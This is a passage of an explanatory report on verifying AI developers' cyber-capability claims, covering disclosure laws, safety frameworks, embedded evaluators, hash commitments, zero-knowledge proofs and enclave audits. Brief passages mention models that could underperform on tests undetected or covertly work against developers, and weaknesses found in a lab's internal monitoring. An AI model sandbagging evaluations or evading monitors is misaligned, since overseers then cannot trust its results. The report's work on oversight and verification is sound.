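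Outsiders could not read the rules of this arrangement either. On 9 September, a coalition urged Trump to release the framework, calling it a "confidential process" in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Without the text, the public can't tell what developers hand over, or whether releasing a model to vetted customers counts as a public release.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed on 29 September, covers training as well as release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The companies monitor their models for cyber and other risks, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it too. All of them report to an independent committee of the company's board. The accord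 creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to under the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

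The roadmap is the only item on this list that the companies have to announce, so an auditor could find that a company's cyber tests were badly flawed and tell the board committee but not the public.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. On transparency about evaluation results, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. Anthropic promised summaries for the public and fuller information for its board and others. Google DeepMind aimed to inform governments about some dangerous models but did not commit to publishing results.

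OpenAI promised to publish information relevant to its decisions about "major deployments", but it did not commit to alerting anyone if a model reached Critical. The August warning about Astra therefore went beyond OpenAI's written policy, and the company deserves some credit for it.

Promises about replication were weaker. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting third parties repeat their evaluations, and both kept discretion over whether to allow it. All twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

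These scores measure written commitments, and a company can do more or less than it has promised. The scores may also be out of date. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and Anthropic has changed its policy since the study. SB 53 should make such changes easier to notice, because it requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days.

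SB 53 also gives these promises some legal force, since a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. According to Stelling and colleagues, the fine for breaking it is up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to publish "as appropriate" is hard to break.

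### Astra and GPT-5.6-Cyber under these rules

The table applies each rule to OpenAI's two August announcements. It assumes that both models were above the computing thresholds.

| Rule | Astra on 7 August: unreleased | GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August: vetted customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Authority only: periodic summary of risks from internal use | Public report due by launch, if the model was "substantially modified" |
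| EU AI Act and Code | Authority only: notification, and a full report if internal use put the model on the market | Mainly the authority: report before any EU launch, with a public summary where necessary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| June executive order | Voluntary, government only | Voluntary, government only |
| White House Accord | Not yet signed | Not yet signed |
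| OpenAI's own framework | No promise to announce the finding | Promise to publish for "major deployments" |

On California's default schedule, even the Office of Emergency Services might not have received a summary of the 6 August finding until early November, two months after OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI may also have argued that a test of hacking ability is not an assessment of the risk from internal use. That argument would be weak, because the company responded to the finding by restricting its own staff's work with Astra.

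Once OpenAI chose to make a public statement about Astra, it had to avoid misleading people about catastrophic risk. It would be hard to show that OpenAI broke this rule, because "cannot rule out" was a cautious description of preliminary results. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish scores to support the statement.

A similar announcement in February 2027 would leave the public in much the same position. New York, like California, would not require a report until the model's release. OpenAI should have an external auditor by then, but the auditor would report to the board committee.

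GPT-5.6-Cyber is a harder case because OpenAI's duty to publish depends largely on whether the model was a substantially modified version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its release to vetted customers seems to count as deployment under California's definition, which has no exception for restricted access, because those customers are third parties. The exception for evaluation doesn't seem to apply, since the customers were using the model to test software, not mainly to evaluate the model.

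SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has been modified enough to require disclosure. OpenAI could point out that the new model did worse than Sol on some tests of skill. But the extra training was in hacking, and the new model refused far fewer hacking requests than Sol, so it would be strange to call the modification minor.

If the modification was substantial, OpenAI had to publish a transparency report by 10 August, and a system card published "at a later date" could not have met that deadline. OpenAI may still have complied with the law, because the required information can appear in a document with any title. The launch post already gave some test results and the conclusion that the model was below Critical. Whether that was enough depends on how brief a summary can be, and on whether OpenAI had also published how far outside evaluators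 were involved in testing this version.

The EU Code lets signatories reuse parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so some of the work on Sol could have counted towards a report on GPT-5.6-Cyber. The AI Office would still have been entitled to that report before any European customer got the model.

The ban on misleading statements matters more for GPT-5.6-Cyber than for Astra, because "below Critical" is a definite claim. But a regulator would probably need OpenAI's unpublished results to show that the claim was misleading, and outsiders would have little evidence to persuade one to ask for them.

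## How can a claim be checked when the model or the tests must stay secret?

A developer that can't publish a model, a test or an exploit can still let a few outsiders examine it and publish their findings. It can also use cryptography or special hardware to prove one narrow fact about the secret material without revealing the rest. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Developers have barely begun to use the cryptographic and hardware methods to check claims about hacking.

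### What can an outside tester see?

The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside testers to get "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
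| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or without its refusals | Minimal, such as the tools the model will have and brief assurances about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model on the tester's own data and see how likely it thought each possible next token was | Substantial, such as how the developer ran its tests and how uncertain the results are | A large jump in ability |
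| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box access is enough to confirm that a model can do something. For the Zero Energy test, AISI needed a version of Astra with its cyber safeguards off, but it didn't need to look inside the model. Black-box access is less useful for checking that a model can't do something, because the result depends on how well the tester prompts it. With grey-box access, testers can train the model on their own examples, which may bring out an ability that it normally hides or refuses to use. That would be useful with Astra and similar models, which could underperform on tests without being detected.

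Deeper access to a model brings more risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who sees the model's probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and that a dishonest tester given a version without refusals could use it to help with a real cyberattack. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and recording what testers do.

Testers also need time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. A short testing period can still be enough if the test is ready beforehand. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, after spending five months building the network for the test.

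### Who chooses the tests, who pays, and who can stop publication?

The main arrangements differ in more than the level of access:

| Arrangement | What the checker sees | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Who can hold findings back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary API access (the interface programmers use) | A released model's answers, with safeguards on | The tester | The tester | Usually nobody |
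| Access with safeguards off | More of the model's ability, often before release | Usually the tester | Varies | Depends on the agreement |
| Review of transcripts and internal reports | The developer's own tests, with some unpublished material | The developer, before the review begins | Varies | The developer can keep passages from the public |
| Staff inside the company | Internal models, records and people, within agreed limits | The two sides agree on a scope | Varies | The developer can require or request some redactions |
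| Government testing | Often an unreleased model | The government body | Taxpayers | The government, and sometimes the developer |

Irregular, the security company that tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, was formerly called Pattern Labs. OpenAI listed it under that name in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), as one of several outside testers that received both early versions and final candidates of the o3 model. OpenAI says that such teams use their own methods, and that their work on GPT-5 included tests of offensive hacking.

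Irregular's private tasks reduce the risk of contamination, and several developers report scores on them. But readers have to trust Irregular about how hard the tasks are and whether it scored them correctly. Irregular can make mistakes, as it did with the tests that left Claude models connected to the internet.

Irregular also works with the companies whose models it grades, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Its report on Astra is some evidence that it can resist this pressure, since Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets just after OpenAI had described one. Readers could judge such reports better if each stated who paid for the work and what the developer could remove from it.

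Government institutes don't depend on developers for income and can handle classified information. But a government may have its own reasons to keep a result secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, but they didn't identify the affected systems.

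This claim resembles the August statement about Astra in giving readers a conclusion with almost no evidence, but it is more credible because the government acted on it. On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. That move is expensive, so the agency is unlikely to have advised it because of a rumour. Both companies are also bringing their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the discovery was the models' work.

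### METR's six staff at Anthropic

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught it. Testing at release would also have been too late to check the August claim about Astra.

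Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

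METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers, so readers can find out if METR thinks Anthropic is hiding something it shouldn't.

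Evaluators' financial independence is less settled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a stake in how safe AI appears. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

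### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
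- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

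None of these assignments tests hacking ability. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they probably won't help anyone judge a claim like "cannot rule out Critical".

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot covers six weeks of work from early December, with access to a few models, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

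Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most for cyber claims. Astra was an internal model on 7 August. An evaluator under these terms could have read every transcript and told the board committee that OpenAI's statement was too strong or too weak, but it could not have told the public until OpenAI released the model.

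Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

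Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Such a delay is normal for a software flaw. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a test was badly designed, because the public might not learn of it until after the model's release.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for starting, but that it has not kept Altman's promise.

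By 4 December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Without that right, readers might have seen only an inconclusive report and taken it as mild reassurance.

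### What METR's reviews added, and what readers didn't see

METR was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before METR staff began working inside the company. These reviews mostly cover sabotage by AI models and the automation of AI research, but a review of a cyber claim would work the same way.

For one earlier review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. It also saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tries to mark where unpublished evidence influenced its conclusions. Readers can therefore see which conclusions they have to take on trust, but they can't check whether the five passages support them.

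Anthropic's report can also change around the time of the review. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. The second covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and METR promised a further update if the actual changes affected its opinions. METR explained the differences between the versions, so readers can see how its view developed. Readers would have no such record if a developer corrected its report privately before publication.

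METR has also tested Anthropic's systems directly. According to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses. Reading a system card would not have revealed them. Even preparing for an outside check can help. While gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found the cyber test runs that the company's July review had missed.

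METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement reveals none of the developer's secrets, and readers learn much more from it than from a blacked-out paragraph. They still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

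### Fixing a date with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file or find a second file that matches. A developer can use this to commit to a finding before revealing it:

1. It writes the finding in a file and adds a long random string.
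2. It publishes the file's fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the contents.
3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the file.
4. Anyone can run the hash function on the file and compare the result with the fingerprint from step 2.

The random string stops people from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only "exploits for 3 of 12 programs", an outsider could compute the fingerprint for every result from 0 to 12 and see which one matched.

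Anthropic used this method for Mythos Preview. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) listed 15 fingerprints in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The fingerprints were for files on subjects including browser attacks, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. The researchers promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. For flaws reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. No outsider seems to have published a check of the files against the fingerprints.

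Until the files are released, the fingerprints prove very little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files "could be empty". None of the 15 fingerprints matches that of a completely empty file, which begins 6b4e0342 under this hash function, but the fingerprint of a file full of nonsense would look as convincing as that of a working exploit. Anthropic also chose the 15 files from what it described as thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so they can't show how many of the rest are real.

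A developer can commit to a test plan in the same way. It could list the programs it will attack, the number of attempts and the result that would count as Critical, then publish the plan's fingerprint before testing begins. Readers could later confirm that it hadn't dropped a program or changed the threshold. A dishonest developer could still commit to five different plans and reveal only the one that suited the results, so the developer must eventually reveal every plan, and readers would need to count the fingerprints to check that it has.

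On 7 August, OpenAI could with little effort have published one fingerprint for its preliminary results and another for Astra's weights. In September, outsiders could then have checked whether the evidence was the same as in August, and anyone with access to the weights could have checked whether the released model was the one OpenAI had tested. The fingerprints wouldn't have shown that the results were true, since a company can fingerprint made-up results. But OpenAI would have had to make them up in August, before it knew what outside testers would find.

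### Proving that an exploit works without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In the usual illustration, somebody wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Somebody who sees the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them, while somebody who is guessing will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

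A developer could prove that it has an exploit on the same principle:

1. It names the exact version of a program and defines success, for example as writing to memory that the program should never touch.
2. Software translates the program into a very large set of equations. Only a genuine run of the program that ends in success can satisfy them all.
3. The developer solves the equations using its secret exploit and produces a proof that it has a solution.
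4. Anyone can check the proof, but can't recover the exploit from it.

This would be much stronger evidence than a fingerprint, because it shows that the exploit works, not just that a file exists. If the equations describe the program correctly, it would support an existence claim about as firmly as a Lean proof does. But like a published test case, it wouldn't show who found the flaw or how many attempts failed. The developer also has to name the program, so attackers would know where to look.

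The main obstacle is the size of the computation. The equations have to account for every instruction the processor carries out, so a small program is far easier to handle than a complete attack on a browser and its sandbox. Charnock and colleagues think zero-knowledge methods probably need to become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them widely. No AI developer seems to have used them to support a hacking claim.

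### Running a secret test on a secret model

Sometimes the developer won't hand over its model and the tester won't hand over its tasks. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running both inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. A chip in the machine can sign a statement of exactly what software the enclave is running, which is called attestation. The procedure is roughly:

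1. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement linking the two.
2. The developer and the tester each check this statement. They then encrypt the model and the test so that only the enclave can open them.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
4. The chip signs a record linking the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.

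Users could later ask for proof that the model answering them has the same fingerprint as the one in the log. That proof would settle arguments like the one over the early and later versions of Mythos Preview.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on three tests with 500 prompts each. The tests covered general knowledge, summarising text and responding to toxic prompts, but not hacking.

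| | Secure enclave | Ordinary graphics processor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics processor and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. AISI has allowed models 100 million tokens for one attempt at a cyber range. An attempt that used them all would take nearly 21 months at the prototype's speed, compared with under six days on the graphics processor.

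Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about fivefold, but they note that this hardware couldn't yet combine several processors, which the largest models need. The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, which probably explains part of the model's lower score. This is a particular problem when the claim is that a model is below Critical, because the attested score would come from a slightly weaker version.

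Everyone must also trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of this hardware. Using enclaves from more than one maker gives better assurance that the score is right, but a single broken enclave could leak the model or the test.

Even with perfect hardware, attestation shows only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. The test may be too easy, the harness may be poor, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. An enclave that releases only a final score hides the transcripts people would need to catch a model cheating. The tester could include a program that looks for cheating, but nobody could check afterwards what it had missed.

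A zero-knowledge proof can replace the secure hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then proves that each answer came from a model with that fingerprint. An outsider can check the proofs without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as "orders of magnitude slower" than theirs, which makes it far too slow for a long hacking test. The developer also has to run the model, so it would see the tester's secret tasks.
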